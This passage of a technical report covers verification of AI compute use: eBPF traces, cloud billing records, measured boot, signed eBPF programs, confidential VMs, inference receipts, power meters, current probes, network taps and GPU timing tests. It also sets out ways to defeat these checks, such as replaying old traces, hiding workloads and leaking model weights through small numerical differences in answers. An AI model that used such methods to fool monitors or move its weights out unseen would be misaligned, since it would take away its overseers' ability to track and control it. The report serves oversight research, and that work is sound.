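Sokolov compares such a log to one written by an aircraft's crew. The crew may be honest and careful, but an investigator who doubts them needs the flight recorder, which the manufacturer sealed and the crew can't open. An eBPF trace is automatic and detailed, like a flight recording, but a deployer who runs it on their own machine can alter it, as the crew can alter their log.

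Keeping the key secret is a separate problem. According to Linux man-pages' *kernel_lockdown(7)*, Linux's lockdown feature is designed to prevent unauthorised changes to the running kernel and block access to cryptographic data in its memory. But the host operator decides whether to turn it on, and a remote verifier can't confirm that setting by querying the same machine. Even a key that nobody could copy would not solve the problem if the device holding it signed whatever the collector sent.

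To guard against old evidence, a verifier can send a fresh random number and require the machine to include it in the signed message. Sokolov tested this with a software imitation of a security chip, and the check rejected a signed message from an earlier session. For a trace, the random number would show that the signature is recent, but not that the events in the trace are.

### Owning a machine, renting one, or renting part of one

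If the deployer owns the machine, it controls the host kernel, the power supply and the network, and no separate cloud provider has records that could be used to check its declared compute use. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposes that cloud providers help enforce AI rules, but acknowledges that many AI developers run their own data centres and that a provider belonging to the same company may have reasons to collude. For these cases, the paper suggests closer supervision, whistleblower schemes or direct inspection by the regulator.

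A deployer can also rent bare metal, which is a whole machine with no provider software on it. The deployer then controls the operating system as an owner would, so its eBPF traces are no more trustworthy than an owner's. But the provider still owns the hardware, runs the network and knows how long the deployer rented the machine.

In the third arrangement, the deployer rents a virtual machine, which behaves like a separate computer but runs on hardware the provider controls. The provider runs the host kernel, and the deployer runs a second kernel inside the virtual machine. The deployer still controls the trace, because the inference engine also runs inside the virtual machine and its uprobes depend on the deployer's kernel.

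The verifier gains a second observer, the provider, which can measure hardware use from the layer beneath the virtual machine without relying on the deployer's kernel. But if the virtual machine has a whole GPU to itself, any readings that come through the GPU's driver again depend on the deployer.

The provider could also interfere with the virtual machine, unless the processor protects the machine's memory. A deployer accused of falsifying a trace could then blame the provider, and the verifier would need to trust at least one of them to settle the dispute.

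### What a cloud provider can see for itself

Heim and colleagues drew on providers' privacy policies, other public information, and interviews with six commercial providers between October 2023 and February 2024. The table gives their assessment of the records relevant to compute.

| Record | Does the provider have it? | Can the customer distort it? |
|---|---|---|
| Type and number of chips, and hours of use | Yes, for billing | Very difficult or impossible |
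| Power draw, and traffic between servers | Some providers collect it | Yes, but possibly at a substantial cost in efficiency |
| Utilisation of the chips' cores and memory bandwidth | Existing tools can collect it, but not easily on bare metal | Yes, but possibly at a substantial cost in efficiency |
| Counts of operations in each number format | Unusual for individual customers, and difficult on bare metal | Yes, but possibly at a moderate cost in efficiency |
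| The customer's code and data | Not normally | Unclear |

The most reliable records are the least detailed. A bill for eight A100s over 24 hours shows that the deployer had 192 chip-hours available. At their 16-bit peak, the chips could perform about 2.2 × 10^20 FLOPs in that time, 87 times what the weight multiplications for one billion tokens of Llama-3.2-1B require. Heim and colleagues call such a figure a theoretical compute budget and regard it mainly as an upper limit.

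An upper limit still has some use. If the deployer claims to have done 10^21 FLOPs of 16-bit work on those eight chips in a day, the bill alone disproves the claim, however convincing the trace looks. Under the American rule on remote access, an inspector also needs the provider's record of rented chips.

To narrow the range, a provider needs to measure actual use, and a customer can distort those measurements by running its workload differently. Heim and colleagues argue that this would be expensive. A customer might choose an unusual number format or leave part of each chip idle, but the better it disguised the workload, the more efficiency it would lose. When a single training run costs tens of millions of dollars, that loss might discourage many attempts.

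Their argument is weaker for inference. They point out that a developer might need more than ten providers to keep a next-generation training run below a well-chosen threshold at each one. Splitting the run would also slow it down, because its chips have to exchange data constantly. Users' requests, however, are mostly independent, so a deployer can spread them over several providers for ordinary reasons such as price or reliability, and no single provider then has a record of the total.

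### What has changed since 2024

Some of the legal and technical background to the proposal has changed. Heim and colleagues based their main example of oversight through providers on Executive Order 14110, which no longer applies.

Heim and colleagues cited a classifier that recognised ten types of AI model from hardware readings with 95% accuracy. They warned that real workloads would vary more than the test data, that customers might try to evade detection, and that even a 5% error rate could be too high when a mistake means reporting an innocent customer to a regulator. Rahman and Tajdari's later tests support that caution, since accuracy fell sharply when the people designing disguised workloads had access to an earlier classifier.

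Power draw has proved less informative than the 2024 table might suggest, because the energy a chip uses per operation varies widely. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* finds that power measurements alone only weakly limit hidden computation. Of the records that a provider holds independently, the bill has changed least in its value as evidence.

### How one analysis rates the mechanisms

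Ansari rated twenty ways to govern inference against four kinds of adversary, each with low, medium or high capability. The adversaries are the model's developer, its deployer, its users, and people who retrain it, and high capability represents a state. None of the twenty is an eBPF trace. The closest is usage accounting, in which the model's provider records the tokens and computing used for each request. The table compares usage accounting with attested inference, which runs the model in a protected area of the hardware that can prove what software it loaded.

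| Capability of the deployer | Usage accounting | Attested inference | Mechanisms rated adequate, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Inadequate | Partial | 9 |
| Medium | Partial | Adequate | 2 |
| High, state-level | Inadequate | Partial | 0 |

Usage accounting works much better against users, and Ansari rates it adequate against them at every level of capability. This makes sense because a customer can't change the meter that the provider runs. The deployer can change it, however, and making the meter more detailed would not make that any harder.

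Ansari rates 17 of the 20 mechanisms as inadequate against a state-level deployer, including all six that monitor inference. Most of them rely on a commercial platform to produce honest records or apply limits, and a state can run models on its own machines instead. The other three, rated partial, are attested inference, cryptographic signatures on an agent's tool calls, and limits on how many requests a customer can make. The first two use cryptography that a deployer can't easily forge, but a state might compromise the hardware maker's or model provider's keys.

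The individual ratings deserve less weight than the overall pattern. Oddly, usage accounting is rated inadequate against a weak deployer but partial against a stronger one. Attested inference has a similar reversal, and Ansari explains neither. A second person independently rated how ready seven of the mechanisms were for use, but not how well they would withstand an adversary. The ratings for attested inference also assume that companies will offer it to customers, which none of the four providers in the study did through its model service.

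The matrix doesn't separate deployers that own their machines from those that rent, so it can't show how much a provider's records would help. Still, it is hard to avoid concluding that protection that depends on the deployer's cooperation weakens as the deployer becomes able to do without other companies' platforms.

### Could a deployer keep its records consistent?

A defender of eBPF traces could reply that falsifying one convincingly would be very difficult. The dimensions of every multiplication have to match the model, the attention computation has to grow with the length of the text, and the running times have to fit the amount of work. Thread records, cache counts and GPU records also have to match one another. A deployer would have to keep all of this consistent for months, through every software update, and one contradiction could expose the deception.

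Heim and colleagues recommend combining measurements because each reveals little by itself, and a careless or improvised falsification would probably contain contradictions.

Combining records helps most when they come from independent sources. Suppose five checks each have a one-in-ten chance of missing a false declaration. If their errors are independent, all five will miss it only once in 100,000 cases. If all five use records from the same kernel, a deployer that can falsify one record may be able to falsify the others to match. The chance that all five miss it could then be close to one in ten.

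An operator who controls the host kernel can falsify nearly all the records in an eBPF trace, because the dimensions, times, thread events and processor counters all pass through that kernel. GPU readings from Nvidia's software also come through a driver in the kernel, so they give the verifier more detail but no independent check.

A deployer may be able to replay a genuine trace from an earlier day instead of inventing a consistent record, because the old trace already has the right dimensions, plausible times and matching counters. Leaving out an entire process is also easier than inventing one, because the remaining records still agree with each other.

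A customer that disguises its workload from a cloud provider has to run it less efficiently, as Heim and colleagues describe. A deployer that changes only its own records can run the hidden workload at full speed. It still needs engineers to do the work and keep quiet about it, and in a large company the risk that one of them talks may be greater than the risk of a technical contradiction. That is a reason to protect whistleblowers, but it doesn't make the trace more reliable.

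The reply is much stronger when the deployer has to match records that someone else holds. Suppose the deployer rents the eight A100s, so the provider's bill shows all 192 chip-hours. One billion tokens at 10% of peak would account for about 22 of them. If the deployer used the other 170 for a hidden workload, it would have to invent about 7.7 billion tokens of ordinary inference at the same efficiency to balance its accounts.

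Customers keep their own bills and usage records, so a verifier could ask a sample of them whether they received close to that many tokens. The deployer could claim that it used the tokens internally. No customer would have a record of that work, and the only evidence would again come from the deployer's own machines.

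## Protecting the probes with measured boot, signed programs and confidential computing

A verifier would have more reason to believe an eBPF trace if it knew which kernel and probes had produced it. Attestation uses hardware to identify them, because the deployer's own software is what's in doubt. A chip signs a statement of what the machine loaded, and the verifier checks that statement against software it has already approved.

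This secures much of the path from the probe to the signed file. But the verifier has to trust the chip maker, and the protection is less useful for GPUs than for CPUs.

### Measuring the boot chain

When a computer starts, the firmware loads a bootloader, which loads the kernel and an initial set of files. In measured boot, each stage calculates a hash of the next one before running it. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if any part of the data changes.

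The machine sends each hash to a security chip, usually a Trusted Platform Module (TPM). Software can't write a chosen value into the TPM's measurement registers. It can only add a measurement, and the chip then calculates:

new value = hash(old value followed by the measurement)

The register's final value depends on every component and on their order. If a deployer boots a kernel with one altered line, the register will hold a different value, and the deployer has no practical way to find later measurements that would restore the approved one.

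The verifier requests evidence by sending the chip a fresh random number. The chip signs the register values together with this number, using a private key that is meant never to leave the chip. The verifier checks the signature against the chip maker's certificate, then compares the values with those it expects from the approved software.

Suppose the verifier has approved a Linux image that includes ProfInfer's probes. If the deployer boots a kernel that records false times, the boot measurements won't match those of the approved image. The verifier may not learn what the changed kernel does, but it can refuse to count that machine's traces.

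Measured boot records only what the machine loads as it starts, so it does not cover an inference engine that starts an hour later. Someone with root access may still be able to alter the running system.

### What Linux adds after boot

Lockdown limits what root can do to a running kernel. Its lower level blocks unsigned kernel modules and direct writes to kernel memory. The stricter level also stops eBPF programs from reading kernel memory, so a verifier would have to test whether its probes still work under that setting. Measured boot lets a remote verifier confirm that lockdown is on, if the approved kernel is built with it on or a measured boot option turns it on.

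Linux's Integrity Measurement Architecture (IMA) logs the hashes of files as the system runs or opens them. It can add each hash to a TPM register, so that if someone edits the log later, it no longer matches the signed register value. This helps with processes that have no probes, such as a second inference engine, because IMA can log the engine's file when the engine starts.

IMA is less reliable for Python software, such as much of vLLM. Spina, Warner and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Framework for Continuous Remote Attestation in Confidential Computing Environments* that it may miss scripts a program loads dynamically and code it generates while running. They also consider hashing model weights at boot too slow, since the files can exceed 100 GB. They suggest encrypting the weights so that decrypting them reveals any change.

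Signing eBPF programs is meant to protect the probes themselves, but it is awkward because Linux rewrites a program while loading it. Linux fills in map identifiers that change on every run and adjusts the positions of fields to suit the running kernel. A signature on the original file would therefore not match the program the kernel runs.

*BPF signing*, in the Linux kernel documentation, describes a way around this. The producer signs a small loader program together with a block of data containing the real eBPF programs. The kernel checks the signature, and the loader then makes the adjustments and installs the programs. The kernel has already frozen the data, so ordinary software can't change it between the check and the installation. Tools built on BCC compile their eBPF programs on the machine being observed, so they would need repackaging before a verifier could sign them this way.

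Kernel developers disagreed about how much the kernel should check. The first version, by Singh, is in the mainline kernel and checks the signature on the loader's instructions, but it leaves the loader to check its own data. Developers concerned with security modules objected that the kernel never checked that data itself. LWN, a news site about Linux development, reported on a rival proposal by Boscaccy for users who need strict audit trails. *Verify BPF signed loader at load time* (2026), from the Linux security module mailing list, shows that on 8 July 2026 a maintainer added a kernel check that also covers the data to the eBPF development tree.

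| Feature | What it adds | Status in Linux |
|---|---|---|
| Lockdown | Limits root's power over the running kernel | In mainline since 2019, but optional |
| IMA | Logs hashes of files that the system runs or opens | In mainline since 2009, but needs a policy |
| eBPF signatures | Show who produced a program and that it is unaltered | First check in mainline; fuller check in the development tree since July 2026 |
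| A rule that requires eBPF signatures | Keeps out unapproved programs | Not the default |

Without such a rule, the kernel still loads unsigned programs and only records whether each program had a valid signature. A security module has to act on that record. In May 2026, Singh proposed in *Signed BPF + IPE Policies* that IPE, a module that restricts which code may run, do this. According to the kernel documentation, no built-in policy module does so yet.

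An eBPF program can enforce the rule, so a verifier doesn't have to wait for IPE. An example in the documentation admits only programs signed with approved keys and logs every decision, including refusals. This helps only if the approved boot image starts the enforcing program before the deployer can load anything else.

A signature doesn't stop a probe from reading the wrong field. The kernel itself checks the signature, so the result can be trusted only if measured boot has shown that the kernel is approved.

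### Moving the probes into a confidential virtual machine

Even with measured boot, the host operator of an ordinary server can access the inference engine's memory. A confidential virtual machine blocks that access. The inference engine, the eBPF probes and a guest kernel all run inside it, and the processor encrypts its memory with a key that the host operator can't read. The processor also prevents the host's software from altering the memory unnoticed.

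In AMD's version, SEV-SNP, a separate security processor manages the key and signs a report containing a hash of the virtual machine's initial state. A basic report covers only the virtual firmware. Measured direct boot extends the report to cover the guest kernel, the initial files and the boot options.

A cloud provider then can't change the guest kernel without the verifier noticing. The deployer still supplies the guest kernel, but the report shows whether it is the one the verifier approved. A deployer that also controls the host kernel can no longer use it to edit the trace, because the records are signed inside the virtual machine before they leave it.

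A deployer with unrestricted root access to the guest could still interfere from the inside, so the approved image has to limit what its own administrators can do.

In *Full Trust Alchemist* (2025), Galanou, Lubitz and colleagues built a system with such limits on SEV-SNP. During startup, a script checks the hash of the main file system against a value in the measured boot options. The file system is read-only and contains the monitoring software and all its eBPF programs.

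Two eBPF programs then act as guards. One is attached to a Linux security hook that runs whenever software tries to manage eBPF, and it allows only one approved process to list, load or update eBPF programs. The other restricts access to the directory that holds the logs and policies. The guards identify the approved process by its ID number, so they work only if nobody can take over that process or alter the guest kernel.

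One component, the recorder, collects evidence through IMA and eBPF. Another, the reporter, creates a new signing key at startup and puts the public half into AMD's signed hardware report, so the verifier can check that a later signature came from this particular virtual machine. The ordinary signed log in Sokolov's example does not allow this check. Each report also includes the verifier's random number.

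Galanou and colleagues tested the system on software builds, where customers may want proof of which source code and tools were used to build a program. The eBPF recorder detects commands that download source code and logs the address and version.

| Operation | Measured cost |
|---|---|
| Checking a 2.6 GB file system at startup | 2.63 seconds |
| Installing the eBPF guards | 0.16 milliseconds |
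| Producing a signed report on one workload | About 12 milliseconds |
| Recording source downloads with eBPF | Negligible |
| IMA during builds of OpenSSL, an encryption library | 3.4% slower with 8 builds at once, 58% with 64 |
| IMA during builds of the Linux kernel | 5.25% slower with one build, 62% with 64 |

IMA had high overhead because it logged file accesses across the whole system, and compiling software opens thousands of files. An inference engine loads its files once and may then run for days, so the overhead would probably be much lower.

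The low eBPF figure is also a poor guide to inference, because the source-code recorder runs when a program starts, whereas ProfInfer's probes fire nearly 4,000 times per token. Galanou and colleagues leave machine-learning workloads to future work. They also exclude attacks that infer secrets from a processor's behaviour and attacks that restore a virtual machine to an earlier state. The second kind matters to a verifier because it could bring back old totals.

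### Checking again while the machine runs

A machine that passes its check at startup can be compromised later. MITRE's *Framework for Continuous Remote Attestation* proposes repeating the checks for as long as a workload runs. MITRE, which operates research centres for the US government, developed the framework with Fr0ntierX and Invary, two companies that sell related technology. MITRE published version 0.9.6 as a draft and took comments until 31 August 2026.

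The framework divides the evidence into three layers. The first covers the hardware and firmware, the second covers the software the machine loaded, and the third covers what happens afterwards. The framework recommends checking the third layer every 60 seconds. Software in the protected environment compares important parts of the guest kernel with their state at boot and looks for unapproved kernel modules. It also uses eBPF to record new processes, network connections and patterns of system calls.

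Spina and colleagues want to compare the evidence with approved values inside the protected environment or right next to it, so that only a signed result of pass, alert or fail leaves the machine. Exporting the evidence would reveal private details, and checking the guest kernel can involve gigabytes of memory.

The same arrangement could suit compute accounting. An approved program inside the virtual machine could calculate FLOPs from the trace and release only a signed total, keeping the deployer's model architecture secret. The framework doesn't define such a total, because its eBPF records are meant to detect intrusions.

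It has the platform vendor set the approved values for the operating system and monitoring software, and a customer can't override them. If a verifier took the vendor's role, a deployer could choose its own model and application but couldn't replace the probes.

The framework also changes a machine's status to fail if it sends no evidence for two minutes by default, twice the normal interval. After a reboot, the machine has to go through the whole process again. A deployer therefore could not simply disconnect the monitoring, run something else for an hour and keep its earlier approval.

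Spina and colleagues acknowledge a gap that bears directly on eBPF. The basic checks look for changes to fixed structures in the guest kernel, but someone with enough privilege can attach hooks that redirect kernel functions without changing those structures. To find these hooks, the monitoring software has to list all active hooks and compare them with an approved list. Any system that doesn't do this must disclose the gap. Spina and colleagues also accept that an attacker who stays within a program's normal pattern of behaviour won't trigger an alert.

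That second weakness matters more for verifying compute use than for detecting intrusions. A deployer that secretly serves twice as many requests with an approved engine starts no unusual processes and may contact no new addresses, so only a probe that measures the amount of work would detect the difference.

### Receipts for single requests

The protected software can also sign a record of each request. *Attested Inference Receipt (AIR)* (Tsyrulnikov, 2026) proposes a format for these records. It is a working draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, an internet standards body, and expires on 6 January 2027 unless someone renews it.

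A receipt links one request, one response, one model and one attested machine, and is usually smaller than a kilobyte. The software inside the protected environment signs it with a key that the hardware report also covers. The table shows how a verifier could check the main entries.

| Entry in the receipt | What a verifier can compare it with |
|---|---|
| Hash of the model's files | A known hash of the approved model |
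| Hashes of the request and response | The original request and response |
| Hash of the attestation document, and boot measurements | The hardware-signed document |
| Running time and peak memory | Nothing outside the receipt |
| Sequence number | Nothing outside the receipt |

The receipt gives running time and peak memory, but no FLOPs or token count. Tsyrulnikov classes both figures as claims by the software, and signing the receipt doesn't make them true. The draft's example of a valid receipt gives a running time of 77 milliseconds and a peak memory of 0 MB, though its small text-processing model would need tens of megabytes. The receipt still passes every check because neither figure affects the result.

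A verifier who has the original text could work out the compute indirectly, by counting tokens. With Llama-3.2-1B, for example, a 1,000-token request and a 500-token response take about 3.2 trillion FLOPs, excluding attention. The verifier would need access to customers' text, or a trusted program that counts the tokens without revealing the text.

Even then, the result would be an estimate of model FLOPs. The model's hash identifies only the stored files, and the receipt does not show whether the engine cached part of the prompt or used speculative decoding.

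Receipts don't show whether any are missing. The sequence number resets when the software restarts, and a gap in the sequence doesn't invalidate a receipt. Tsyrulnikov suggests adding an outside log to which deployers must submit every receipt. In compute accounting, as with traces, a deployer that withholds a receipt would get no credit for the work it covers.

The current version also covers only the CPU. In one test, the software issued receipts on a machine with an H100 in confidential mode, but the receipts contained no evidence about the GPU. The draft forbids presenting such a receipt as proof that the GPU was protected.

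### When protection also blocks the probes

Hardware that prevents the host operator from reading a program's memory also blocks the host's probes. The conflict is sharpest with Intel's SGX enclaves, which protect part of a single program and have no guest kernel in which eBPF could run. Uprobes fail there, and Kariuki and colleagues found that ordinary eBPF programs can't read an enclave's memory either, and that their attempts fail silently.

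An extension to Linux lets eBPF programs read an enclave's memory, and a probe designed for enclave code takes about 2.8 microseconds, nearly six times as long as an ordinary uprobe. Both rely on Intel's debugging features, which also let the host read and change the enclave's memory. Those features are unavailable in production enclaves, so programs there have to include their own monitoring.

A verifier who wants protected evidence can't accept the debug setting as a workaround. Tsyrulnikov's draft tells anyone checking a production system to reject hardware that reports a debug mode, and MITRE's framework requires evidence that debugging has been off since startup.

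Confidential virtual machines avoid the worst of this problem because eBPF can run in their guest kernel. But a cloud provider's own probes can no longer examine the customer's software, so the provider has only outside records, such as bills and power draw.

Nvidia's H100 GPU disables its performance counters when confidential mode is fully on, because the readings could leak information about the protected work. A developer mode turns the counters back on but removes protections, so a verifier can't have full protection on this chip while using a method like WAVE, which relies on those counters. Neutrino instead counts tensor operations by adding instructions to the GPU routine, so its method might still work if the approved software included it.

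GPU attestation is more developed. According to Spina and colleagues, a GPU's signed report can include its model, its firmware version and whether confidential mode is on. They want a separate report from every GPU, so a machine with eight H100s must produce eight, and one failure counts against the whole machine. These reports show that the GPUs are genuine and correctly configured, but not how much arithmetic they did.

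For some CPUs, the verifier can check the report directly against the maker's published certificates. A GPU's report may instead go through an online service that the maker runs, and the verifier then has to trust the company to run that service honestly as well as to build the chip honestly.

### What attestation leaves uncovered

Attestation identifies software, so its value depends on how well the verifier has examined that software. If an approved engine has a flaw that lets the deployer store false matrix dimensions, the measurements will match even though the trace is wrong. The verifier also has to approve every update, which could take more work than any other part of the scheme if the engine changes each week.

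Attestation covers only machines that take part, and only while they do. If a server with eight GPUs provides valid evidence for 20 hours of a day, the other four hours leave 32 of its 192 chip-hours unexplained. A server that the deployer never enrolled produces no failed check, so the verifier still needs an independent list of chips.

Attestation also depends on the physical security of the hardware. A confidential virtual machine protects against the host's software, but a deployer that owns the building can open the server and tamper with the chips. This is a reason to give attestation more weight when the deployer rents, because tampering would then require the provider's help.

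### Whether to trust the chip maker

There is a practical case for relying on attestation now. The hardware is on sale, and Galanou and colleagues note that Microsoft's and Google's clouds already support confidential virtual machines. Their measurements suggest that collecting the evidence takes seconds at startup and milliseconds per report. To falsify an attested trace, a deployer has to find a flaw in approved software, break the hardware's protection or obtain a signing key.

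This may be enough for a company that answers to a domestic regulator, because the chip maker is a separate business with little reason to help one customer deceive the regulator and a lot to lose if caught. Ansari's ratings of attested inference support this view.

Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* argues against relying on chip makers' signed reports when the two parties are rival states. The working paper, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research organisation concerned with risks from advanced AI, assumes that each government may collude with all its domestic companies, so it does not treat chip makers as neutral. If China verified American data centres through reports signed by AMD, Intel or Nvidia, it would be trusting companies under the jurisdiction of the state it was checking.

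Inspecting the chips would not resolve this. Cankaya cites research in which changing the impurities that manufacturers add to silicon created a hidden flaw. The change added no circuits and did not alter the layout, so even an electron microscope would be very unlikely to reveal it. In nuclear arms control, researchers have tried for three decades to build electronics that both sides could trust, and by Cankaya's account they succeeded only with extremely simple chips.

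Designing new AI chips would also take years, while Cankaya wants a system that states could install within weeks or months. Someone would have to guard the chips, whichever ones states used. Cankaya considers tamper-evident seals a useful extra layer, but doubts that they can soon give full assurance against a state with unknown capabilities. Cankaya's alternative relies on monitored buildings and network taps, with each side using processors it trusts.

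The supply-chain objection is strong because neither side can disprove it. Cankaya doesn't show that current chips contain such flaws, but a treaty partner would need evidence that they don't, and no accepted method can provide it for a processor as complex as a GPU. The objection is much weaker when an EU authority is checking a company's benchmark figure, because falsifying that figure would hardly justify the effort of planting a secret flaw in the processor.

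Cankaya's own reasoning allows some use of attestation between rivals. A state that wants to cheat in secret has to avoid every check every time, so an additional check can deter it even if that check might fail. Cankaya objects to relying on hardware keys and seals as the only defence. A verifier could still require attested traces, as long as it did not credit a deployer with chip-hours based on those traces alone.

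## Checks that do not depend on the operator's software

Attestation leaves the verifier relying on chips inside the machine it is checking. The verifier can also gather evidence from outside the machine, with a meter on the power cable, a device on the network cable or a person in the building. A deployer can't alter this evidence just by changing its kernel. It would have to change what the machine does or interfere with the verifier's equipment.

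### Power draw

Every operation a chip performs uses energy, so readings from a meter on the power feed should put an upper limit on how much work the chip could have done. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham calculate how much extra work could have run before the energy total became too high for the declared work to explain. They assume that the meter is trustworthy and that the declared work ran.

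The estimate of how much work could be hidden is a fraction of the machine's capacity, which is the number of operations it could perform over the same period in the declared number format. The fraction grows with the amount of declared work, and with the verifier's uncertainty about the energy each declared operation took and about overhead, the power a GPU draws apart from its arithmetic. It shrinks if hidden operations take more energy. The hidden work must also fit into the machine time that the declared work leaves free, so the fraction is zero on a fully occupied machine.

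On an A100, a 16-bit operation used between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), depending mostly on the numbers being multiplied. The overhead could be between 60 and 101 watts. With these figures, the worst-case fraction is 1.16. It can exceed one because hidden work may use a faster number format than the declared work.

The figure of 1.16 assumes the worst value for every unknown, and perhaps no real workload could reach it. But in one test, a machine did hidden work worth at least 0.41 of its capacity while its total energy use still looked consistent with an honest declaration. The table shows how the worst case falls as the verifier learns or assumes more. Each row keeps the knowledge and assumptions of the rows above it and adds to them.

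| What the verifier knows or assumes | Hidden compute it can't exclude, as a fraction of capacity |
|---|---|
| The declared work ran in its declared number format | 1.16 |
| The energy the declared work needs, from rerunning it at a known clock speed | 0.34 |
| Hidden work takes at least as much energy per operation as two tested pieces of a language model | 0.071 |
| The GPU was in use throughout, so its overhead was never that of a cold chip | 0.059 |

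The second row already requires a trustworthy way to observe the GPU's clock speed, which no verifier has. Without it, rerunning the work leaves the fraction at about one. The last two rows are assumptions about the hidden work and the state of the chip. The 0.059 therefore shows how far extra information could lower the fraction, and is well beyond what a meter can do today.

At these rates, the weight multiplications for the billion tokens on eight A100s would use roughly 0.8 to 1.5 kilowatt-hours. The uncertainty in overhead is 41 watts per GPU, or 7.9 kilowatt-hours for all eight over a day, so the meter reading could hardly show whether the declared work had run at all.

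The uncertainty is probably larger for real inference. The measurements come from large multiplications that reuse their data, whereas decode constantly fetches weights from memory. Kimpson, Baker and Graham expect the location of the data to affect energy use much more in workloads like decode.

A meter would still reveal a careless deployer's hidden work. If the trace showed the GPUs idle for the other 170 chip-hours while a hidden workload drew 250 watts per chip above idle, the meter would record an extra 43 kilowatt-hours. A meter might also reveal invented work, if the GPUs drew too little power to have done it. The paper doesn't test this, because its method takes the declared work as given.

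All the figures come from A100s in one cluster, and from the GPU's own energy counter instead of an outside meter. An outside meter would also record cooling and power supply losses, which would increase the uncertainty. No version of the calculation yet covers a whole data centre.

### Electrical signatures

Rapid changes in current can show what kind of work a GPU is doing. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 and sampled the current ten million times per second, for five seconds at a time. They recorded 17 language models during training and inference, along with 25 non-AI workloads.

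One classifier distinguished training, inference and other work with 97% accuracy on models it had not seen before. Training is easiest to recognise by the optimizer update, which changes the model's parameters and does not happen during inference.

Gargiulo and Kulp also tested four ways of disguising training as inference, which reduced training speed by 28% to 69%. They trained the classifier on three disguises at a time and tested it on the fourth. It detected three of the four disguises at least 99% of the time and the other 48–88% of the time. An additional rule raised that last rate to at least 98%.

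Classifiers that use Nvidia's telemetry do a similar job, but they depend on readings that pass through the host. To mislead an outside probe, the deployer has to change the workload, which slows it down. The probe could therefore expose a false trace that showed ordinary inference while the GPU was training a model.

It would be much less useful against undeclared inference, because the classifier puts all inference in the same category and doesn't identify the model or count tokens. The probe also can't register steady current, so it doesn't replace a power meter.

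Gargiulo and Kulp tested a single GPU. Their method needs physical access and probably continuous on-site monitoring, and a large data centre might need thousands of probes. But deployers may find coarse measurements easier to accept. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a summary of an AI verification meeting that the research organisation FAR.AI co-hosted, notes that coarse data is an advantage when the parties worry about leaking commercial secrets.

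### Network taps and reruns

Cankaya proposes recording a machine's network traffic to find out which requests it answered. A network tap copies the traffic on a cable without interrupting it. In this design, taps cover every link between a group of AI servers and the outside world, and guards and sensors make sure no other link exists.

The traffic contains customers' text and the deployer's secrets, so the tap sends the verifier only hashes of it. The deployer keeps the traffic, or a way to reproduce it, and can't later substitute different traffic because the hashes wouldn't match.

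Weeks later, the verifier can pick some of the hashes at random. The deployer must then supply the matching traffic to a sealed group of computers inside the data centre, some belonging to the deployer, some to the verifier and some to a third party. These computers check the traffic against the hashes, rerun the model on the recorded input, and compare the new output with the recorded one. A result leaves the group only if the computers agree on it.

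The verifier doesn't need to rerun everything. If a fraction p of the records is false and the verifier checks n of them at random, its chance of finding at least one false record is:

chance of detection = 1 − (1 − p)^n

With 300 checks, the verifier has a 95% chance of catching a deployer that misreports 1% of its records. It needs 3,000 checks to have the same chance of catching one that misreports 0.1%. These numbers don't depend on total traffic, so larger data centres don't need more checks.

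Cankaya doesn't discuss eBPF, but this method could expose several kinds of false trace. If the trace listed a small model when a larger one had produced the answers, rerunning the small model would not reproduce them. A genuine trace from an earlier day would also fail, because its requests wouldn't match the traffic hashed on the day being checked.

The main gap is work that produces no outside traffic. In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) design the tap in more detail and acknowledge that it is meant to stop the results of hidden workloads from leaving unnoticed, not to directly prevent the workloads. If a deployer generated training data and kept it inside the tapped cluster, the verifier would have no record to sample but would still need to account for the chip-hours used.

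An operator might also hide some results in ordinary answers to get them out. Reruns that tolerate small numerical differences leave room for about 0.1 bits of hidden information per token. In a cluster of 200,000 GPUs that each produce 2,000 tokens per second, this adds up to 40 megabits per second, enough to send out a one-terabyte model in under three days. Cankaya and colleagues think exact reruns could reduce this rate towards zero.

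To make an exact rerun possible, the deployer has to record the hardware type, the model weights, the software versions and how it divided the model between chips. It also has to record the batch size for every pass, because batch size can change the order in which a GPU adds numbers, which changes the rounding errors.

A zero-knowledge proof could replace the rerun. It would let the deployer prove cryptographically that it ran a calculation without revealing its data. Such proofs are still slow. Cankaya cites a system that needed 803 seconds on an A100 to prove one pass over 2,048 tokens through a 13-billion-parameter model. Three thousand such proofs would take about 670 A100-hours, which would be feasible for a large deployer.

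Nobody has yet tested the complete tap design. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months, since stock exchanges and military networks already use similar parts. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a report from Oxford, says that verifying data centres could be possible within a few years with serious effort. One scheme it describes would need purpose-built hardware in the data centres and a separate data centre that both sides had verified.

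### Timing and memory tests

A verifier could look for hidden work inside the cluster by giving a GPU a task and timing the answer. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* describes four such tests for cases where neither the host nor the GPU is trustworthy. The first three check for competition from other work, and the fourth checks whether data has stayed in the GPU's memory.

| Test | What the GPU has to do | What delays the answer |
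|---|---|---|
| Hash puzzle | Try inputs until one produces a suitable hash | Other work that uses the GPU's memory and processing units |
| Sequential calculation | Repeat a step many times, each using the last result | Other work on the general-purpose cores |
| Matrix puzzle | Multiply large matrices | Other work on the matrix-multiplication units |
| Memory test | Calculate a hash from random data stored earlier | Fetching the data from outside the GPU's memory |

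Monfared, Ganji and colleagues ran the tests on an H100 and an older data-centre GPU, the T4, with language models running at the same time. Larger models generally caused longer delays. In the memory test, they stored 60 GB of random data on the H100. The answer took over 350 milliseconds longer when the data was in the host's memory instead. Qwen2.5-72B was too large to fit beside the test data, so some of the data moved to the host, which caused a detectable delay.

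The first three tests run continuously, so they use extra power and slow down inference. The memory test runs at random moments and had a negligible effect on speed, but the data takes up most of a standard H100's 80 GB.

That overhead would matter less on a GPU that the deployer declares idle, as with the 170 unexplained chip-hours. If the trace shows no activity but the GPU responds slowly, the verifier has a reason to investigate. Cankaya also suggests filling all of a machine's memory with random data to show that there is no room for anything else. For a group of servers, this would take tens of minutes for working memory and hours for storage drives.

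These tests can't identify the program causing a delay or measure how many FLOPs it performed. Monfared and colleagues don't report rates of false alarms or missed detections, and they say the tests don't prove correct execution.

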